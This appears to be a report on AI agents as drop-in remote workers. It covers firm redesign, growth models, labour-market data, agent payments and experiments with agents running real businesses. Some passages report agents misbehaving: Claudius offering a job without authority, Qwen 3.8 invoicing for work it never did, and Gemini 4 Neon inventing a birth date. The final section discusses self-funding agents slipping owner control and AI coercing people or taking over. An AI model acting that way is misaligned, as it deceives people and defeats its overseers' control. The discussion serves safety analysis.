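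Suppose a worker takes eight minutes to do a four-step task. Giving the AI any single step saves her no time, because checking the step takes longer than doing it. But suppose the AI does all four steps, she checks each attempt in three minutes, and it retries until the result is right. If it gets each step right with probability q, she spends an average of 3/q⁴ minutes checking. This is less than eight minutes only when q is above about 78%, so improvements below that level save her no time. At 90%, she spends 4.6 minutes, saving 3.4.

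Now suppose the third step is a phone call that only the clerk can make. With q at 90%, the AI is worth using only for the first two steps, and it saves her 0.3 minutes. If the firm could move the call to the end, the AI could do the other three steps in one run and save her 1.9 minutes. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the extra saving comes entirely from redesigning the process.

Demirer and colleagues compared records of how people use AI with lists of the tasks in each occupation. People were more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the neighboring tasks. Where the tasks suited to AI were scattered through a job, people used AI for fewer of them. These are correlations, and a language model inferred the order of the tasks in each occupation. But the main patterns also appeared in business processes where practitioners had written down the order of the tasks.

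### When the remaining human step becomes more valuable

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step can ruin the whole product. Suppose a payment is right only if someone matches the invoice correctly and someone approves it correctly. If each step is done correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other, 64% of payments are right. Raising the accuracy of approvals to 90% adds eight percentage points. If an agent matched every invoice correctly, the same improvement would add ten points, so a good approver would be worth more.

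Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when a machine takes over one task, a worker can spend more of her limited time on the others and do them better. Her pay may therefore rise while AI takes over part of her job. If tasks depend on one another in this way, forecasts that only count the tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that that 10% could expand to fill a lawyer's day, or the firm could need fewer lawyers. Employers may also change what the job involves. If AI reads the scans, a hospital could ask its radiologists to oversee the AI as well as advise other doctors, or hire a specialist to oversee it.

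The O-ring argument that workers will remain valuable holds only while people do at least one essential step better than agents. It applies well to today's agents, but a true drop-in worker could do those steps too.

### Map the process or train on the result?

Both sides so far assume that either an agent has to fit into a firm's process or the firm has to change that process. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick considers whether firms could ignore the process altogether.

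According to the old "garbage can" theory, organizations make many decisions through chance meetings of people, problems and solutions. Mollick describes research by Ruthanne Huising on employees who mapped how their companies really worked. They found processes whose results nobody used and teams duplicating one another's work. If agents need to know how a firm works, someone has to make such a map first, which can take months.

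The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that AI systems built on human expertise tend to do worse than general methods that use more computing power. AlphaZero, for example, became better than any person at chess by playing against itself. A firm that followed this lesson would define what makes a sales report good, supply examples and train an AI system to produce one without prescribing the steps.

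Mollick asked Manus and ChatGPT agent for the same chart of chess ratings. Manus's makers had written detailed instructions for it, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of its results. When Mollick asked for the chart as a working spreadsheet, only ChatGPT agent's version was free of errors. This was a single request, and Mollick left the larger question open.

Training on results works only if the firm can recognize a good result soon enough. A spreadsheet is easy to check, but a bad decision about whether to send a hotel a reminder may lose the firm a customer a year later. Some steps that look pointless also have a purpose. If a second signature stops one fraud in 20,000 payments, an agent trained on a few thousand payments could learn to skip it. Mollick has since told Insight Partners, an investment firm, that businesses are safer if their customers value the conversations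 that produce the output rather than only the output itself.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if it improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after their 2025 essay, they argue that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption. Developers still have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025.

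Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is about programming. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. It cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If coding became eight times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% gain would mean that coding had been about 26% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 36%. The calculation is rough because more lines of code don't necessarily mean faster progress, but it shows that little is left to gain from faster coding alone.

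Aschenbrenner could reply that integration is needed because current models are weak, so better models will remove the need. This argument seems right about old software and unread documents, which agents can increasingly handle, but it is less convincing about laws that require a signature or a supplier that refuses to change its invoices. Narayanan and Kapoor also want law and custom to keep people accountable, so their forecast is partly a recommendation that governments may not follow.

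### Companies that cut staff

Several companies have linked job cuts to AI, but the details rarely show an agent taking over a job.

| Company | What it announced | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | In 2024, an AI assistant doing the work of 700 customer-service agents | In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and it recruited people again |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | In July 2025, 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot | It reversed the cuts in August and said it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant |
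| Block, payments | In February 2026, 4,000 job cuts, citing AI | It had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure |
| Snap, social media | In April 2026, about 1,000 job cuts, mainly citing AI | An activist investor had been demanding lower costs |
| Intuit, accounting software | In May 2026, 3,000 job cuts alongside deals with AI companies | Its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI |

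Klarna and Commonwealth Bank came closest to using AI as a drop-in replacement for workers. Both later reversed course, which shows that employers can overestimate AI, but the technology they used was much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined the Block, Snap and Intuit cuts and concluded that AI was mostly an excuse. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI already in use. New York State asks companies to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. That is probably too low, because companies may like to mention AI to investors but not to a labor department.

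### Firms built around AI

New firms have no existing processes to replace, so they show more clearly what reorganization can do. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared US startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026). Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, and the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally, which implies that the AI-native firms were worth about a third more per employee.

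Some of this may reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI, and the founders of these firms may differ in other ways. But Kim and Koning found that startups were replacing large teams mainly by building AI into the product they sold, not just by adding AI tools to existing workflows. An AI-native accounting firm might sell software that pays its customers' bills and never employ an accounts-payable clerk.

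A randomized trial gives stronger evidence that firms find it hard to work out how to reorganize. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganized around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others. According to Demirer and colleagues, all the startups had the same tools and training, so the difference came from knowing what to change.

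### Agents that employees bring to work

Personal agents have spread much faster than firms have reorganized. An employee can connect one to her own accounts without waiting for the firm to integrate it. In the monitoring data that Lorica cites, Meta's Muse accessed corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and later at 39%. OpenAI's Dots reached 18% in two weeks, partly because 85% of companies had already approved ChatGPT.

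This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that agents able to use existing accounts can skip much of the integration work. But a company counts even if only one employee uses an agent, and the agent has not replaced that employee. The agents are also unreliable. In a nine-day test, four of them monitored six websites for new items, and none found much more than half of the items.

### Is a worker the right thing to copy?

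Some critics think developers are wrong to model agents on remote workers. A firm creates a role for a person to fill, but it may need something simpler, such as correct payments. Developers who copy the employee may give an agent more independence than the work requires, with broad access and goals it pursues for weeks. The critics prefer narrower services, which are easier to check and limit. The wholesaler could use one service to match invoices and another to flag changed bank details, and neither would need permission to send money.

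Brynjolfsson makes an economic version of this objection in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that replacing people in existing tasks creates less value than helping them do new things, just as cheaper clay pots could never have made an ancient kingdom as rich as a modern economy. He also cites his earlier finding, which predates today's agents, that none of 950 occupations consisted entirely of tasks machine learning could do.

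But narrow services bring back the integration work that a general agent would save, which is most of such an agent's appeal.

### What would separate the two views?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that forecasts about AI and jobs differ partly because of different assumptions about how fast AI will spread and how well firms will adapt. Slow adoption doesn't yet show whether agents will fill existing jobs or firms will reorganize around them, because agents still make too many mistakes to hold most jobs. A sudden jump in adoption wouldn't show this either, since Aschenbrenner predicts one when drop-in workers arrive, and Demirer and colleagues' model produces one when AI becomes good enough for firms to redesign their processes.

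A better test would compare firms that use the same reliable agent. If the drop-in view is right, firms that keep their old duties, logins and approvals should gain nearly as much as firms that reorganize, and the difference should shrink as agents improve. If the redesign view is right, the difference should persist or grow.

Researchers could test this by giving the same agent to several hundred ordinary firms and helping a random half of them reorganize. They would need to follow the firms for several years, because the ones that reorganized might do worse at first. They could also record what happens when a clerk leaves. If the drop-in view is right, many firms will give the clerk's duties to an agent unchanged, whereas if the redesign view is right, most will rewrite the duties first.

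## How much would automating remote work change output and employment?

How firms adopt agents affects how soon remote work is automated. The size of automation's effect depends on how much of the economy's work is remote and how well extra remote work can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists disagree so much about these factors, and about how capable AI will become, that their models' estimates range from an output gain of less than 2% by 2030 to an economy more than ten times as large.

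### Remote jobs and remote tasks

Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of US wages. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett counted tasks instead of jobs. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database as remote or not, and it labeled 34% as remote.

The two figures are similar, but Barnett's remote tasks are spread across many jobs. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. He suggests that Dingel and Neiman got a higher figure for whole jobs because they asked what people could do from home in a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call in place of an examination. For a drop-in remote worker, 13% may be the more relevant number, since a firm can hand over a whole job only if all the important parts are remote. But it is a share of occupations, which vary widely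 in how many people they employ, and Barnett checked only a small sample of GPT-4o's labels.

### Why the elasticity of substitution matters so much

Barnett models the economy with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, A is the level of technology and α is the weight of remote work. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

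Suppose α is 0.34, output and both kinds of work start at 1, and agents then supply more and more remote work while other work stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the remote term shrinks toward zero as R grows, and output can never exceed (1/0.66)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times as much remote work | Most that output can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
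| 0.8 | 3.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 4 | 240 times | No limit |
| 10 | 300 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is low, the wholesaler could have a million clerks and still ship only as many boxes as its warehouse staff can load. If it is high, customers would buy software, advice and entertainment instead of boxes. Barnett compares this with past automation in farming, which became so productive that it shrank to 1% or 2% of US output, and in textiles, which became a larger part of Britain's economy after mechanization.

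Barnett's own scenarios use elasticities of 0.5 and 10, with 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work. He also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other work. In the low scenario, this adds 17 workers to every 66 already doing that work, an increase of 26%, and 1.5 × 1.26 is about 1.9, so the economy roughly doubles. In the high scenario it grows more than tenfold, which over a decade would mean growth of more than 25% a year. Barnett considers the high scenario more likely.

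### What the pandemic can tell us about the elasticity

Barnett's case for a high elasticity rests partly on 2020, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted, and millions of people had stopped working altogether. Barnett inferred that remote work can easily replace in-person work. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other, which suggests a value of about 4.

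In a published reply, a critic objected that the tasks people took home in 2020 were the easiest to move. An accountant working from home is still doing accounting, so the change in where she works is not evidence that more accounting could replace bricklaying. Government spending also supported output that year.

The critic's other objection is that the elasticity may not stay constant. In the reply's example, the economy consists of an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Customers switch easily between the two, but each firm needs remote and other work in almost fixed proportions. At first, cheap remote work makes accounting cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the elasticity for the whole economy is about 10. But accounting also needs some non-remote work, which soon runs short. Output stops at about 2.3 times its starting level, while Barnett's formula would let it grow 300-fold.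 The critic chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows only that a high elasticity today doesn't guarantee explosive growth. But nobody has observed anything like a thousandfold increase in remote work, so Barnett's high scenario depends on the elasticity staying high far outside the range of the data.

Barnett acknowledges that output may instead have held up in 2020 because people could already do most of their work remotely. He argues that this wouldn't change his conclusion, because AI would then have more work to take over. But it would change the size of the effect. If 60% of work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its original level before any workers changed jobs, which is still a very large increase but much less than tenfold.

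### Epoch AI's model of full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model that also includes investment in AI. In the model, spending on chips and research lets AI do more kinds of tasks, the extra digital workers raise output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

GATE's default elasticity is only about 0.6. With 34% of tasks automated, the formula above would limit output to about 1.9 times its starting level. But GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. At 90% of tasks the limit would be about 35 times, and at 100% there would be no limit. GATE also lets AI do physical work without robots, so its results are a poor guide to the effects of automating remote work alone.

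Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. They also added three obstacles to the model: developers earn only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

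Potlogea and Ho don't take the model's dates literally. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times the actual amount. They suggest that investment may be too low, but investors may also know about obstacles the model leaves out.

The GATE model is of little use for studying unemployment because, according to its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), displaced workers in the model either move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or leave the labor force permanently.

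### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models what happens to displaced workers in more detail. It divides US jobs into "cognitive" occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and all others. The cognitive group is broader than remote work, since it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, as in Barnett's low scenario.

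| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
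| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose typical answers about AI's abilities and use imply outcomes close to the substantial scenario.

Even the extreme scenario is much milder than Barnett's high one. It covers less than four years, and AI makes the affected work only 2.2 times as productive, whereas Barnett multiplies the amount of remote work by at least 100.

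Unemployment rises in the model because cognitive workers' pay falls too slowly to keep them all employed, and because they have trouble finding other kinds of work. In the extreme scenario, an accounts-payable clerk's search for a job outside the cognitive group is only 4% as effective as that of someone who already works outside it. The 17.9% unemployment rate in the table depends as much on a guess about how quickly employers adjust pay as on guesses about AI. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If it adjusted very slowly, their unemployment would reach 24%.

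The extreme scenario also divides the gains very unevenly. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% while output rises by 32%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive all of the increase. Pay outside the cognitive occupations is 34% higher because workers there have become relatively scarce. Keeping cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

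The model leaves out the further job losses that could follow when unemployed people spend less. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

### How much text work can AI already do?

The scenarios depend on how many tasks AI will be able to do. Mertens and colleagues tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of tasks from O*NET. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Averaged over all the models, the success rate was 64% in office and administrative work and 50% in law.

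If progress continues at the same rate, the best models will produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Employers would also need more reliable models than those in the study, which reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

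The test also favors AI in other ways. GPT-4 filtered out tasks on which a language model could save little time. Each remaining task came with all the information needed, and the model only had to write a reply of up to 700 words. It never had to open a file, use a program or ask a colleague. The results therefore support the view that AI could soon do most of the writing and analysis in office jobs, but they don't show whether it can use a computer.

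### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change in employment is among young people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follow payroll records from 25,000 US firms that employed 4.6 million people in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between then and April 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 12% (3.8% a year) in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 7% (2.0% a year) in the least exposed.

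The gap is much smaller for workers of all ages combined. Employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home, and Lambert and Schindler, cited by the Stanford lab, found that remote work could explain the fall. Firms may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see in person. But an earlier Stanford study found that the decline among young workers remained after accounting for remote work and interest rates. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI.

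Young people's employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to Claude, but it showed no clear relationship with use in which people and Claude work together. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but it is only a correlation.

### Productivity

If agents were doing a lot of work that people used to do, output per hour should rise. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economist, sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". He finds that AI's clear effect so far comes from spending. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, he estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%, and by about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. The increase is much smaller than the amount spent on data centers because most of the equipment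 is imported. The buildout has also lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.3 together with the stock market boom, so AI may have created more jobs than it has destroyed.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic view, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investments. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder, which grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year of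 data can mislead, but these figures are weak evidence that AI has caused a productivity boom.

Executives' reports also suggest that few firms are using AI to replace staff. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

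### Could agents be visible in these figures yet?

None of these figures separates the effects of agents from those of chatbots. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations began to diverge years before agents could complete much office work, so agents can't have started the trend, though coding agents may have added to it recently. The Stanford data end in April 2026, seven months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Effects appeared earlier in freelance markets, but most clients there were probably using chatbots too.

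A fairly large change would also be hard to detect in national statistics. Suppose agents had replaced one in ten of the 1.6 million US bookkeeping clerks, and none of those replaced had found other work. In a labor force of about 170 million, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

Today's weak effects are compatible with very different futures. The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues start from the same position in mid-2026, and almost all their divergence comes after 2027. To detect agents' effects sooner, researchers would need payroll records linked to data on which firms have given agents access to staff accounts, and for which jobs. They could then check whether those firms stop filling the same positions when people leave.

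## Could an agent that uses any computer act in the economy on its own?

An agent that replaces an employee still works for an employer. The wholesaler would own the accounts its agent used, keep whatever the agent saved and decide when to switch it off. But an agent good enough to do remote jobs could also buy, sell and hire, so some researchers ask how much it could do without a person in charge. The table shows three degrees of independence.

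| Degree | Example | What computer use adds | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on instructions | Reordering paper for the accounts-payable clerk | Buying from websites whose owners never planned for agents | The money, and usually approval of each purchase |
| Running a budget under an owner | Managing a shop | Finding suppliers, placing advertisements, applying for permits | The company, its bank account and its lease |
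| Earning and spending with no one in charge | Selling services to pay for its own computing power | Looking for work and customers on ordinary websites | No owner, so no legal identity to borrow |

An agent with general computer use can fill in the online forms that shops, banks, job sites and government offices built for people, so it needs no special arrangement with each of them. This matters more as the agent becomes more independent. Someone could build a connector to one paper supplier, but nobody can know in advance which sites an agent will need when it starts a business.

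### Who is the buyer when software clicks "buy"?

For decades, the law has accepted contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If the wholesaler's agent orders 5,000 boxes instead of 500, the wholesaler will probably have to pay for all 5,000, unless the supplier must have known the order was a mistake.

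When two programs make a deal, it can be hard to say what anyone knew. In 2017 a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell a currency at about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the contracts were valid. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and found he had not set out to exploit a mistake. This test will be harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody writes down its choices in advance.

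The agent is not a party to any of these contracts. It can't own property, sue or be sued, and whatever it earns belongs to the person or company that holds the account. A company is a legal person without being human, but people have to register it, and a bank will ask who they are. US banks must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. Computer use lets an agent fill in the form, but the agent lacks some of the required details, such as a date of birth.

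Lawmakers could give AI systems legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU did not adopt the idea. Legal personhood would let a victim claim against money the AI held. But the people behind the AI could leave it with very little money, and the victim would then be worse off than if the law had held those people responsible.

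### What Muse and Dots may buy

Today's personal agents mostly spend money when a person tells them to. Meta's Muse can keep comparing products after its user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Users can also let Muse read their e-mail without letting it send any. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which can issue a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. The user still has to check the order, because the card's limit doesn't prevent mistakes such as buying shoes in the wrong size.

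Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer and browser, and looks for ways to help by reading the apps its user has connected. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a Dot that noticed its user had forgotten to invoice a client, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a recently bought TV is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request, again after approval.

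Payment companies are preparing for agents that ask for approval less often. Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and choose when it needs approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The agent could then make some purchases without the user checking out each time, and Visa would handle fraud detection, disputed charges and refunds. An agent limited by a spending cap instead of approvals would be closer to running a budget. Errors would still have to be resolved, and Link tells customers to contact the agent's developer if the agent chose the wrong product.

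These agents can already operate an ordinary checkout page, so the new arrangements are mostly about permission and trust. *Meta partners with Shopify to power Muse AI checkout* (Albu, 2026) reports that Shopify has opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocks Muse from its store. Most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

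### Agents that run shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions to make a profit and the warning that Claude would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on workplace chat, while people stocked the shelves. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", which lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

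Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic found these procedures more useful than a second agent, Seymour Cash, appointed as chief executive. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, presumably because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please.

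Both agents were also ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for a future month, a kind of contract US law has banned since 1958. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. An employee pointed out each of these mistakes in time. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers directly, so a person checked every purchase.

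Andon Labs has since tried larger shops. In April 2026 it gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, so an agent can handle a good deal of real paperwork. It was worse at ordering supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. In November it was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that Mona's computing costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

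People provided the legal identity. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that Andon Labs signed the café's lease itself. People also kept control of important decisions at the company's San Francisco store, where a Claude-based manager called Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

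### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a new version of the Turing test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, rather than pass for a person in conversation. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. He expected people to approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents, so passing would show that an AI can run a budget, not that it can act entirely on its own. He thought an AI might pass in as little as two years.

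In simulation, agents already multiply their money more than tenfold. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, with a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was finishing with an average of $15,515, 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace would take almost five more years to reach that amount.

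Unlike a simulated vending machine, a new business has to find its own customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model was given a working phone app, a computer and $350. After 24 hours the app had gained five users and no revenue, and the experiment had lost $447, most of it presumably the cost of running the model. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. The agents spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on computing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done, which the researchers voided.

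The latest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a browser and e-mail. The agents could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. The costs in the table are revenue plus losses, excluding computing power.

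| Model | Sales | Revenue | Costs | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Fable's result is more promising. It sold energy reports to builders and same-day funeral programs, and earned back about 41% of its costs. All its customers came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4% and the same average price, Fable would have taken in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover its costs. This estimate is rough because two funeral orders brought in almost half of Fable's revenue, and more orders would have cost more to fulfill. Three days is also a very short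 time to judge a new business.

The models behaved differently when a website asked them to act as a legal person. Astra refused to accept terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable would not enter a false birth date, but Neon twice made one up. An agent can therefore get past some forms by lying, but the bank or website could close an account opened with false information.

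### Why safety researchers watch this threshold

An owner can normally stop an agent by cutting off its money or computing power. An agent that earned enough to cover its own costs would depend less on any one owner, and if its goals differed from what its developers intended, it would have money to pursue them. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs created its first vending test as part of a set of evaluations for dangerous abilities. The company also thinks well-supervised autonomous businesses could make goods and services cheaper.

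Even a rich agent would depend on people to run power stations and make chips. Cotra therefore also considers a much later milestone, "self-sufficient AI", in which AI systems control enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labor. She watches for it because an AI that wiped out humanity would presumably need to survive afterward. In a debate with Lee, she says she thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

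Lee's main objections are about robots. He thinks their hands are far less capable than human ones, and that a machine that needs weekly repairs can't replace a body that works for decades. He also expects delays even once a robot works, citing sidewalk delivery robots he saw six years ago that seemed ready to spread everywhere but still haven't. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and that AI is improving quickly. She also thinks very advanced AI might not need humanoid robots, perhaps because it could invent small self-replicating machines based on biology.

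They also disagree about scale. Lee thinks going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. If factories now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and output doubles annually, they will have made 100 million after about 13 years. That is within Lee's range but about three years too late for Cotra's ten-year forecast, which would require faster growth, fewer robots or another route.

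Lee accepts that AI could run a society a decade or more before robots can do all the physical work, by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people because, for example, someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine breaks. Cotra thinks the number matters a great deal for safety, because if AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough who were willing to help. She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to measure the number.
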